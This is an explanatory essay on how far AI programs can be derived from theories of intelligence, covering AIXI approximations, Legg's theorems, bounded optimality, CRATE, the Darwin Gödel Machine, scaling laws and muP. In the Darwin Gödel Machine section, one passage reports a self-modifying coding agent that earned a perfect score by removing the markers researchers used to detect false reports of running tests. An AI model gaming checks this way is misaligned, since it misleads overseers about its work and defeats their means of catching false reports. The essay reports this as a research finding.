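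Most useful improvements are harder to prove. Suppose a robot finds a new way of recognising obstacles. To prove that adopting it will earn more reward, the robot needs axioms detailed enough to imply what it is likely to encounter and how well the method will work. Even a thousand successful trials prove nothing unless the axioms specify how past trials bear on future ones. The proof must also account for how the change affects every later rewrite. The robot has to search for this proof with a version of Levin search, which at first takes the same exponential time. And by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some true statements can't be proved from the machine's axioms, so it will miss any improvement that depends on proving one.

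Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, people can't do much either. This isn't convincing, because people often adopt improvements without proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later self-rewriting program in the same spirit, tests its changes instead of proving that they are improvements.

### Powerful predictors can't be simple

Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) proves that no computable theory of prediction can be nearly as simple and general as Solomonoff's. This holds even if the predictor has unlimited time, memory and data, and only has to reach some point in a sequence after which it makes no more mistakes.

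The proof uses the same kind of opponent but also depends on the opponent's length. The opponent consists of the predictor plus a short instruction, say 50 bits long, to flip the predictor's output. So a 1,000-bit predictor always fails on some sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of at most 1,050 bits. A predictor that learns every sequence with a complexity of up to 10,000 bits must therefore have a complexity of at least about 9,950 bits.

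A complexity of slightly more than 10,000 bits is also enough. Legg's predictor is given the number of programs of up to 10,000 bits that print forever. It runs all programs up to that length side by side until that many have printed enough symbols, then predicts with one that matches the data. Most of the predictor's complexity therefore comes from this count, which no theory could supply for every length because no general procedure can compute it.

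Legg's other theorem limits what can be proved about powerful predictors. If a formal system proves only true statements, a short program could search its proofs for one showing that some particular predictor learns every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits, and then print that predictor. The program might need 1,000 bits for the system's rules and about 20 more for the number one million, so any predictor it printed would have a complexity of only about 1,020 bits. But a predictor that learns all those sequences needs nearly a million bits, so the program never finishes and the system contains no such proof. Legg estimates that, for reasonable choices of system and machine, there are no proofs of this kind above a complexity of around 1,000 bits.

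Legg concludes that elegant and highly general computable theories of prediction "simply do not exist", and that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. He extends both conclusions to reward-seeking agents, since they have to predict the results of their actions.

People who hope to derive a powerful program from a short theory can reply that a short program can take in complexity from its data. Much of Legg's own paper supports this. A simple predictor that looks for repetition can learn a sequence that repeats the same billion random bits, although the sequence is vastly more complex than the predictor. Legg also describes a single short predictor that learns every sequence whose first n symbols some program can produce in fewer than 2^n steps, for all large enough n. After seeing n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and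 copies the next symbol from the first program whose output matches the sequence so far. By the 300th symbol, the limit of 2^n steps is larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The sequences this predictor can't learn are so slow to compute that no real machine could produce much of them.

So Legg's theorems don't rule out a short program that can learn anything a real computer could generate. But his short predictor needs roughly 4^n steps, and any predictor fast enough to use fails on some sequence that takes hardly longer to generate than the predictor takes to run. Such a sequence can be made by running the predictor and outputting the opposite of each prediction. The predictor then gets every symbol wrong, so seeing more of the sequence doesn't help.

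How much this matters depends on whether the world contains such sequences. Cryptographers try to create similar ones, using short, fast programs whose output looks random to anyone without the key. The weather, by contrast, doesn't adapt to defeat forecasters. Legg's results rule out a proof that a simple program will learn to predict every sequence up to a high level of complexity. A simple program might still learn well in the actual world, but its makers would have to rely on narrower proofs or on tests.

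### The best program for a given machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a different standard of rationality because the usual ones ignore the time it takes to think. A perfectly rational agent always takes the best action at once, which no machine can do in an interesting environment. A weaker standard requires only that the agent eventually work out what the best action would have been, but a chess program that meets this standard may take 10^50 times too long. An agent could also reason about which calculations are worth doing, but that reasoning takes time too, and is often harder than the original decision.

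One proposal is to look for the best program instead of the best action. An agent is bounded optimal if no other program its machine can run would earn a higher expected score in the environments it faces.

They illustrate the idea with a model of a mail-sorting facility. In a simplified version, suppose a machine can read postcodes using three methods. A quick method takes 0.3 seconds and is right 80% of the time, a better one takes 0.9 seconds and is right 95% of the time, and the best takes 2 seconds and is right 99% of the time. Half the letters have to be sorted within 0.5 seconds and half within 1.5, and the machine can't tell which are which. The best method never finishes in time. Using only the better method sorts 47.5% of all letters correctly, and using only the quick one sorts 80%. Running the quick method first, and then the better one if there is still time, sorts 87.5% correctly,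 the highest share possible with these methods.

Bounded optimality avoids several of AIXI's problems. Only finitely many different programs can fit on a real machine, so at least one must have the highest score. Nobody needs to know whether a program would eventually finish, because one that doesn't answer in time gets a low score. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), a paper on agents with limited computation, notes that AIXI's definition doesn't account for the work saved by doing a calculation once and reusing the result. Under bounded optimality, a program that stores results scores higher if they help it later.

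But someone still has to find the program. A machine with room for a 1,000-bit program can run about 10^301 different programs, and trying them all is the same kind of search that makes AIXItl too slow to use. Someone also has to specify the environments and the score, which Solomonoff's prior was meant to make unnecessary. One could average over all computable environments instead, but then nobody could calculate the scores exactly.

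Russell and Subramanian found provably optimal programs for simple classes of machine whose task was to choose and order ready-made methods, as in the mail example. They also proposed a looser standard, under which a program is good enough if it would match the best program when run on a machine faster by some constant factor. This standard makes proofs easier and lets engineers combine good components, but a guarantee that ignores constants can be useless in practice, as Hutter's "fastest" algorithm shows.

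Researchers also disagree about where to begin. Hutter suggests treating AIXI as a master design and deriving practical agents by restricting it. Russell and Subramanian suspect, but have not proved, that designs that ignore computing time are poor starting points for finding bounded-optimal ones. The mail sorter example gives this some support, because the most accurate method would still be useless if it ran slightly faster, and the best program relies on a method that a machine without computing limits would never use. Russell and Subramanian also warn that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating, in which case researchers could find it without learning much about intelligence.

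## How well have programs built from such theories performed?

Every working program based on AIXI has to replace part of the theory with something that takes less computation. The best-known is an agent from Hutter's group that learned to play Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes this agent, which replaces both halves of AIXI's formula. It uses a fast method called context-tree weighting instead of the sum over all programs, and it samples possible futures at random instead of planning through all of them.

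### Predicting from the last few bits

Context-tree weighting encodes everything the agent perceives in bits, and considers only hypotheses in which the next bit depends on the most recent bits. Each hypothesis is a tree that specifies how far back to look. One tree might use only the last bit if that bit is a 1, but the last two bits if it is a 0. For each case that a tree distinguishes, the method counts how many 0s and 1s have followed so far. If *a* 0s and *b* 1s have followed, it estimates the probability that the next bit is a 1 as (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1).

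For the data 010101 used earlier, with the first symbol set aside as context, there are only two trees that use at most one previous bit. The first uses no previous bits, only the counts of the other five symbols, three 1s and two 0s, and assigns them a probability of about 0.012. The second predicts each symbol from the one before it. Since a 1 follows every 0 and a 0 follows every 1, it assigns the same five symbols a probability of about 0.12. Both trees started with the same weight, so the second is now ten times as probable. Averaging their predictions by these weights gives a probability of 0.80 that the next symbol is 0.

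Trees that look back up to five bits already give 458,330 hypotheses, and Veness and colleagues allowed up to 96 bits in some games. The method still averages over all the trees exactly. At each point in the tree, it gives half the weight to stopping there and half to looking one bit further back, so a new bit changes only the points along one path. Bigger trees start with less weight, much as longer programs do in Solomonoff induction. The error bound also holds, with the length of the tree's description replacing the length of the program, but only if some tree predicts the environment well.

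### Sampling the future

In the Pac-Man test the agent has 4 possible actions and 65,536 possible observations. Looking just four steps ahead would mean averaging over about 5 × 10^21 sequences, even ignoring the rewards. The agent instead runs a few hundred simulations with its learned model:

1. Choose an action, favouring those that did well in earlier simulations and those it has rarely tried.
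2. Draw a percept at random from the model's prediction.
3. Repeat until the simulation reaches a new situation, then choose actions at random up to the horizon.
4. Use the total reward to update the average for each action along the way.

With enough simulations, these averages converge on the values that full planning would give with the same model.

AIXI explores through planning alone, which Veness and colleagues found intractable except with unrealistically short horizons. They therefore made their agent choose actions at random some of the time, and less often as it went on. In Pac-Man, almost all of the agent's early actions were random, and about half still were after 69,000 cycles.

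### Scores on nine games

The agent came close to the best possible score on eight of the nine test games:

| Game | Difficulty | Average reward per cycle | Cycles of experience | Search time per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze | Every position looks the same | 0.50 | 5,000 | 0.1 s |
| Cheese maze | Several positions look the same | 1.28 | 2,500 | 0.5 s |
| Tiger | Clues about which door hides a tiger are 85% reliable | 1.12 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
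| Extended tiger | The agent must sit to listen and stand to open a door | 3.97 | 50,000 | 12.6 s |
| 4 × 4 grid | Every position looks the same | 0.24 | 25,000 | 0.3 s |
| Tic-tac-toe | The agent isn't told which moves are legal | 0.60 | 500,000 | 4.1 s |
| Rock-paper-scissors | The opponent has one slight bias | 0.25 | 10,000 | 2.5 s |
| Kuhn poker | The opponent plays a game-theoretic equilibrium strategy | 0.06 | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s |

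In rock-paper-scissors, the agent averaged 0.25 a round, which is easy to confirm by hand as the best possible score. The opponent always repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random, so the best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, and then play paper, which is certain to win. Kuhn poker uses only three cards, but the agent needed five million cycles to learn it. The best possible average in that game is 1/18, or about 0.056.

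Pac-Man was much harder. The agent didn't know the layout of the maze. It could detect only adjacent walls, any food or ghosts in its line of sight, the smell of nearby food, and whether a power pill was active. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. Its score rose with more experience and more simulations, though nobody knows the best possible score.

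Veness and colleagues' agent matched or beat two other general learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every game they tried. Active-LZ learned more slowly and couldn't handle tic-tac-toe in a reasonable time. U-Tree did well on most games but became too slow for long runs. The researchers had to write and tune their own version of U-Tree because none was publicly available, which makes that comparison a little less reliable.

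Hutter called the agent a "practical breakthrough" because it learned all these games without any domain knowledge. The agent wasn't given the rules, but people still chose how to encode each game in bits, how much history the trees could use, how far ahead to plan and how much to explore. The agent planned 2 steps ahead in poker and 12 in the grid, for example, and choosing a good horizon depends on knowing something about the game. Veness and colleagues said it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

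### Later AIXI agents

*Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) describes an agent whose trees can represent richer hypotheses, based on the answers to yes-or-no questions about the whole history. A human operator can also give the agent new models while it runs, and it weights each model by how well it predicts rewards. The researchers call it the richest direct approximation of AIXI to date and tested it on tasks that included controlling epidemics in contact networks. It adapted quickly to better models but relied on the operator to supply them.

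The agent in Kim and Lee's *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) predicts the total future reward of each action directly, without modelling the environment or planning. Kim and Lee proved that it eventually acts almost as well as possible, provided that its hypotheses include the truth about the rewards its own behaviour brings. AIXI has no such guarantee. They tested a version that uses context trees on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, small games that earlier work in this line had also used. It earned more reward than the 2009 agent in the same computing time, but they had cut the older agent's running time and, on the grid, its simulations. The older agent can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation.

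A stronger predictor, such as a neural network, could replace the trees, but planning makes its errors more dangerous because a planner tends to choose actions that its model overrates, often ones that the training data rarely covered. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, proved a limit on how far such errors can distort a plan's estimated value. For example, if total rewards lie between 0 and 1, the predictor's log loss in training is only 0.001 bits per episode worse than the ideal mixture's, and the plan never makes any situation more than 10 times as common as it was in training, then the plan's estimated value is within 0.06 of the ideal mixture's estimate. If the plan has a 30% chance of entering a less well covered situation, the possible error rises to 0.36. The result applies to any kind of predictor, but using it requires knowing the excess loss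 and the coverage figures, which ordinary training scores don't reveal.

### Deriving a transformer from compression

Since 2018, the computer scientist Yi Ma has led a research programme that starts from compression instead of reward. The textbook he wrote with Buchanan and others grew out of this programme. The programme's best-known product is CRATE, a network that resembles a transformer, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer for images cuts a picture into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and then revises the tokens in a series of layers.

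Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, began by defining a good set of tokens. Imagine points scattered along two lines that cross. Specifying a point normally takes two numbers, but it takes only one if the line is already known. They wanted the tokens to be spread out overall, cheap to describe once their group is known, and mostly made up of zeros. In symbols, the network should increase:

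R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀

Here Z is the set of tokens, R is the number of bits needed to describe them all together, and Rᶜ is the number needed when the groups are known. The last term counts the numbers that aren't zero, and λ sets how much they matter. The derivation then goes roughly as follows:

1. Use calculus to find the small change in the tokens that reduces Rᶜ fastest. After some approximation, this step closely resembles attention, the part of a transformer in which tokens influence one another.
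2. Find a small change that sets more of the numbers to zero while keeping the tokens spread out. This replaces the other main part of a transformer layer.
3. Treat the two steps as one layer, and stack many layers.
4. Learn the groups for each layer from data, using ordinary training.

CRATE came close to an ordinary transformer in tests on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories. A version with 22.8 million adjustable numbers classified 70.8% of the images correctly, compared with 72.4% for a vision transformer with 22.1 million. With pre-training on a larger dataset, CRATE reached 79.5%. An earlier paper, also called *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023), says that the design was kept as basic as possible and wasn't meant to match heavily engineered transformers.

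CRATE is evidence that a derived network can work on real photographs. But Yu and colleagues already knew which design they hoped to explain. ReduNet, an earlier network that the group derived from a simpler version of the objective, didn't perform competitively at scale. They then generalised the objective so that optimising it would produce something like a transformer layer. CRATE's resemblance to a transformer is therefore weak evidence that transformers work because of compression.

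Measurements of trained networks make the explanation look incomplete. In *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models* (2024), researchers tracked the objective across CRATE's layers, with its sign reversed so that lower is better. In untrained networks, the objective fell through roughly the first nine layers and then rose. Training made the objective worse, even as the network got better at its task. The researchers suggest that the steps derived from the theory compress too much and discard useful information, which training then has to restore.

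Making CRATE larger also required changes to the derived design. *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision* (2024) made three and used more images for pre-training. A small model then scored 76.5%, and a larger one that cut images into much finer patches scored 85.1%. *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (2026) derives a version of CRATE that consists only of attention.

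### Learning games from objects

AXIOM (2025) applies active inference, the version of Friston's free energy principle that covers choosing actions. Conor Heins and colleagues at the company VERSES built it to learn simple video games quickly. It uses four Bayesian mixture models. The first divides each image into objects, and the second sorts the objects into types. The third keeps a collection of simple motions, and the fourth learns to predict motion and reward when objects of certain types come close to each other. AXIOM adds components when the existing ones fit badly and regularly merges redundant ones. It chooses actions based on the reward and information they are predicted to bring.

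The researchers tested it on ten games for 10,000 steps each. On average, it earned at least as much reward as DreamerV3 and BBF, two strong neural-network learners. It used at most about 1.6 million adjustable parameters, compared with 420 million for DreamerV3.

This efficiency is impressive, but much of it came from AXIOM's assumptions about objects. The games consist of simple coloured shapes that mostly move in straight lines, which is exactly what those assumptions describe. The same team designed the games, and VERSES sells the technology, so results on games chosen by others would be more convincing.

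### Testing improvements instead of proving them

Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine required a proof of every improvement, but the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), by Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues, relies on tests. It keeps an archive of coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write or fix software. In each round it picks an agent, usually one with a good score, and has it propose a change to its own code. It then tests the new agent on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works. Weaker agents stay in the archive because a later improvement may build on them.

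After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Versions without the archive or without self-modification did worse. The changes were mostly practical, such as improving the file-editing tools and generating several solutions before choosing one.

The machine improved the code around a language model without changing the model, which could already program, so the experiment doesn't show that a simple program can become intelligent by rewriting itself. One run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000.

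Tests also leave loopholes that proofs would close. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had run tests. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers they used to detect false reports.

### Searching for short programs

AlexNot, a 2026 program that Case and Danger describe in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, is closer to Solomonoff's original idea. They built it without a neural network to solve ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden rule is applied. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so nobody can program the rules in advance.

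AlexNot searches for programs that compress the examples, balancing each program's length against its errors. The search is evolutionary, mutating and selecting programs, and it approximates a Bayesian mixture by keeping a range of plausible answers. Blind search would take far too long, so Case and Danger added pattern-matchers for concepts that almost all people share, such as movement, counting, and same or different. The pattern-matchers are a large and well-chosen inductive bias, because the puzzles are built from these concepts.

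On the public test puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, AlexNot scored 13.33%, using 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger compare this with the top 2025 contest entries, but leading neural models have since scored far higher. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6% on a less public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at about $14 each. It solved about six times the share of puzzles that AlexNot did, at roughly 400,000 times the cost per puzzle.

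Combining AlexNot with the neural network that won the 2025 contest gave a score of 31.53%. Case and Danger present AlexNot as evidence that program search can add something to neural networks, but they don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. A second version of AlexNot recovered known equations from small, noisy sets of measurements.

### Keeping the proofs

Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, Kosoy's *Stringological sequence prediction I* (2026) keeps the proofs by predicting only highly repetitive sequences. It replaces Kolmogorov complexity with the number of lines needed to build a sequence when each line can only join two earlier pieces. If the lines are A = 01, B = AA, C = BB and so on, 20 lines produce more than a million symbols.

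The Thue–Morse sequence, 01101001…, is a harder example. It starts with 0 and repeatedly adds a copy of everything so far with the 0s and 1s swapped. Each doubling takes about two lines, so a million symbols take about 40 lines. The number of mistakes Kosoy's main predictor makes is at most proportional to the number of lines times the logarithm of the sequence's length. For a million symbols, that limit is about 40 × 20, or 800, times a constant. A context tree of any fixed depth would never stop making mistakes on this sequence, because no fixed number of recent symbols always determines the next one.

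The predictor uses LZ77, the compression method behind zip files, which replaces repeated passages with references to earlier ones. On sequences like this, its total running time grows only slightly faster than their length. But Kosoy's guarantee covers far fewer sequences than Solomonoff's. Solomonoff induction would learn the digits of pi, because a short program can print them, but as far as anyone knows they aren't repetitive. For a sequence that isn't repetitive, Kosoy's guarantee allows a mistake on every symbol.

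### Where the missing generality came from

All of these programs can run because their designers restricted the space of hypotheses, and the choice of restriction determined which guarantees still hold. Context trees and Kosoy's repetitive sequences have enough structure for exact mathematics, so their predictors are fast and have proven guarantees, but the proofs establish little about data outside those classes. AXIOM and AlexNot use richer hypotheses, about objects or small programs, but nobody has proved that their searches will find a good one, so the evidence for them comes from test scores.

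Narrowing the hypotheses also requires knowledge from another source. Veness and colleagues supplied settings for each game, Case and Danger supplied basic human concepts, and CRATE learned from large sets of images. A mathematical theory can explain how to use such knowledge without providing it. The Darwin Gödel Machine is the only one of these programs that worked on problems from professional software projects, and it relied on a language model not derived from a theory of intelligence.

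## How much of present-day AI was derived from theory?

Nobody derived large language models from a theory of intelligence, but mathematics supplied several of their parts. A language model is a neural network that takes some text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its main parts have quite different origins:

| Part | What it does | Main origin |
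|---|---|---|
| Log loss | Scores the predictions during training | Probability theory |
| Gradients | Show how to change each adjustable number | Calculus |
| Learning from reward | Makes successful answers more likely | Decision theory and calculus |
| Transformer | Turns the text so far into a prediction | Experiment, with some arguments about computing cost |
| Training text | Provides the examples | Rules of thumb and experiment |
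| Size of model and dataset | Determine much of the cost and quality | Measurement (scaling laws) |
| Learning rate | Sets the size of each training step | Measurement, sometimes theory (muP) |

### What mathematics supplied

A model gets the lowest average log loss by assigning each token its true probability. Suppose the next token is A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. A model that assigns A a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.88 bits, while one that assigns it 0.9 has an average loss of 1.10 bits.

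Reducing this loss requires its slope with respect to every adjustable number, or parameter. The chain rule of calculus gives these slopes. If a tiny increase in one parameter raises an intermediate result by three times as much, and an increase in that result raises the loss by twice as much, the slope is 3 × 2 = 6. Working backwards from the loss gives every slope in one pass. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that this pass takes about twice as much computation as the prediction. Finding the slopes by changing a billion parameters one at a time would take a billion predictions.

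Developers then train the model further with rewards, such as 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem. The classic theory of learning from rewards is based on Bellman's equation, from the 1950s. It defines the value of a situation as the reward for the best action plus the expected value of the situation that follows. AIXI's formula applies the same principle, working backwards from the end of the agent's life. Temporal-difference learning adjusts a learner's estimates of value so that they come closer to satisfying a version of the equation.

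Policy gradients, a related method, adjust the model's behaviour directly. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. If a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts, its average reward is 0.2. A correct answer earns 0.8 more than average, so training raises the probability of its tokens with a weight of 0.8. A wrong answer earns 0.2 less, so training lowers the probability of its tokens with a weight of 0.2. Calculus shows that, on average, small steps of this kind increase the expected reward.

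All these methods are older than large language models and would work with many kinds of network and data. The theory doesn't specify which network to train or what text to train it on.

### What came from trial and error

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a system for translation. According to the paper's note on contributions, some of the team evaluated "countless model variants".

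"Attention Is All You Need" gave a good theoretical argument for attention, but the argument was about computers rather than intelligence. Earlier networks read text one token at a time, so a signal from the first of 1,000 tokens had to pass through about 1,000 steps to reach the last. Attention connects all the tokens in a fixed number of steps, which also lets chips process them in parallel.

Other choices had weaker support. To decide how much one token should influence another, attention multiplies two lists of 64 numbers pair by pair and adds the results. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large totals would make the slopes too small for training. If the numbers are random, with an average size of about 1, the total is typically about √64, or 8, so they divided the total by 8. They also tried two ways of encoding the order of the tokens, got nearly identical results, and picked one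 because it might work better on longer texts.

Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's designers, later tested layers in which one set of outputs multiplies another. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), one such layer raised the average score on a set of language tests from 72.8 to 74.0. Shazeer offered no explanation and attributed the success to "divine benevolence". These gated layers became widespread, but according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), researchers still don't understand well why they work.

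The choice of training text was not based on theory either. Kaplan and colleagues used web pages that Reddit users had shared in links with at least 3 "karma", a score based on other users' votes. They treated this score as a sign that people found the page interesting or useful.

Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year, mostly because of many small improvements like these rather than a few breakthroughs such as the transformer.

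### Scaling laws came from measurement

A scaling law is a measured regularity that links a model's error to its size, data and computing power. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that, with enough data, the loss closely followed a power law:

loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the tokens. The formula uses natural logarithms. Converted to bits, the loss is about 3.4 per token for a billion parameters and 2.9 for 10 billion. Each doubling of N multiplies the loss by 0.95. Halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters or, by a similar law for computation, about a million times as much computing.

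The network's shape had little effect on its loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Developers could therefore use small experiments to predict how much a larger model would improve, without knowing why it would improve.

Laws fitted to measurements can be wrong, though. According to Kaplan and colleagues' fit, a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model about 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. Chinchilla, the model they trained this way, outperformed larger models trained on too little text.

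The simple formula also can't hold forever, because it implies that a big enough model would predict text perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the more realistic form, L = L∞ + A × C^−α, where C is size, data or computation and L∞ is a floor that scaling can't get below.

Theorists have since tried to explain the power law. Many suspect that it comes from power laws in the data, such as Zipf's law, under which the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common, the third most common about a third as often, and so on. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) questions how well existing theoretical models represent real language. No theory can yet reliably predict an exponent like 0.076 before someone measures it.

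### A recipe from infinitely wide networks

Theory provided a usable recipe for setting the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. A rate that is too high makes training break down, and one that is too low wastes computation. Developers can't afford to train a huge model many times to find the best rate, and the best rate for a small model is usually wrong for a large one. In one test, the best rate shifted about tenfold as the network's width grew from 256 to 8,192 units.

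Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues worked out how to correct for this by studying what happens as the width goes to infinity. Their method, described in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), is called maximal update parametrization, or muP. The main idea is about how sums grow:

1. Before training, a unit adds up many random terms, which partly cancel out. If each term is 1 or −1, the sum of 100 terms is typically about 10, and the sum of 10,000 is about 100.
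2. Training pushes the terms in a common direction, so the changes it makes don't cancel. Changes of 1 in each of 10,000 terms add up to 10,000.
3. Starting weights and learning rates that suit a narrow network can therefore make a wide one blow up.
4. muP scales both in each layer so that a training step changes the layer's output by about the same amount at any width.

With the usual training method, muP sets the learning rate of most layers in inverse proportion to their width, so a rate of 0.016 at a width of 256 becomes 0.001 at a width of 4,096. The same reasoning changes the transformer's attention step, which multiplies two lists of 64 numbers pairwise and adds up the products. Once training has aligned the lists, this sum grows in proportion to their length rather than its square root, so muP divides the sum by 64 instead of 8.

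Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used muP to transfer its settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model. The large model reached a loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings, and did about as well as the published model twice its size. The comparison is flawed because the rerun mistakenly used a different form of attention and was trained at lower numerical precision. But in separate tests on another model, copying settings without muP made training fail completely.

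Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, note that many openly documented models use variants of muP, and see signs of similar methods in Llama 4, Grok-2 and GPT-4. But they found that muP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training. After that, updates stay in proportion mainly because of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. The version of weight decay that works best in practice overrides muP's scaling. They could get most of muP's benefit by raising the learning rate more gradually at the start.

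A recipe based on measurement can also do better than one derived from theory. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) trained models with up to 3 billion parameters and fitted a formula for the best learning rate. Doubling the model's size lowers the rate by 14%, and doubling the training text lowers it by 22%. Models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens, then scored higher on English and Chinese tests with the fitted rate than with muP. This isn't a clean test of the original theory, since Zhou and colleagues had to combine it with several later extensions to suit their type of model. *GQA-μP* (Chickering, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that deriving muP for a new design can be difficult.

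In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026), one change to the standard set-up made hyperparameters carry over about as well as they do with muP. Proofs have also lagged behind practice. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) credits Hayou with the first formal proof that the best learning rate carries over between widths, but that proof covers only linear networks.

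muP is still the best case here of theory leading to a practical method, because engineers had not found these rules by tuning alone. But a method can work without fully confirming the theory behind it, and this one makes training cheaper without explaining why the trained model is capable.

### Does the bitter lesson count against theory?

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. In 1997, a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Search and learning from self-play succeeded at Go 20 years later. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton thinks built-in knowledge helps at first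 but later holds progress back.

This counts against theories of what minds contain. Sutton wants researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents, because the world's complexity is endless. He says vision researchers have discarded ideas such as edges and generalized cylinders, and Marr's theory of vision relied on edges and similar building blocks. Sutton's argument would also count against AXIOM's assumptions about objects.

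"The Bitter Lesson" is much more favorable to theories of learning. Sutton would build in only "the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity". AIXI fits that description almost perfectly because it only learns and plans.

But the lesson leaves out the need for efficient search. No amount of computing power is enough to run AIXI, and Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search fails in almost every realistic domain, including chess. Progress came from making the search more efficient, for example with better priors and learned estimates of how good a position is. Even the 1997 chess program used rules for judging positions that human experts had helped to tune, and Sutton accepts that modern vision networks build in convolution.

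Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" supports the goal of a general theory of learning, but not the claim that people can derive a working program from one. The methods Sutton praises succeeded because researchers tried them with enough computing power. Researchers also still have to choose an inductive bias weak enough to be general but strong enough to make learning practical with the available computing power, and using more computation doesn't settle that choice.

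### A mechanics of learning

In April 2026 Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argued that theory is starting to catch up. They expect a "learning mechanics" that describes how training moves a network's parameters, much as physics describes how forces move objects. It would predict overall quantities and average behaviour, not the path of every parameter. They give five lines of evidence:

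1. Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly. Networks without nonlinear steps, for example, learn the strongest patterns in the data first.
2. Infinitely large networks are easier to analyse. Depending on how the weights shrink with width, a very wide network either learns new internal features or barely changes the ones it started with.
3. Simple laws, such as scaling laws, describe some overall quantities well.
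4. Theorists can separate the effects of settings such as width and learning rate, as in muP.
5. Different networks often behave alike. Two different designs for generating images can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures.

One of the simple laws concerns the sharpness of the loss, which measures how steeply it curves. Near the bottom of a valley with sharpness s, each step at a learning rate r multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − rs. With a rate of 0.01, a sharpness of 150 gives −0.5, so each step overshoots the bottom but ends closer to it. A sharpness of 250 gives −1.5, so each step ends farther away. The boundary between the two cases is 2/r, which is 200 here. When researchers use the whole dataset for every training step, the sharpness typically rises to about this boundary and stays there. Theorists can largely explain why it stops there, but not why it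 rises in realistic networks.

The last line of evidence is less reliable, because whether two networks look alike inside depends on how researchers measure similarity. Simon and colleagues also admit that engineers found today's training methods largely by trial and error, and that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning".

Simon and colleagues answer several objections to the whole project. To people who say that decades of work should already have produced a theory, they reply that the most interesting systems are recent, that experiments are now cheap and that other sciences took decades too. To the objection that theorists understand only networks far simpler than language models, they concede that a full account will take a long time but say that partial theories such as muP are already useful. To those who want a theory of data instead, they say that both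 are necessary.

Simon and colleagues answered the objection that AI will understand itself before people do by saying that AI working alone was unlikely to suddenly solve the theory of deep learning. That answer looks weaker now. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI has since produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with computer-checkable proofs. Simon and colleagues also argued that people need a theory they can understand themselves if they are to oversee AI, and that point still stands.

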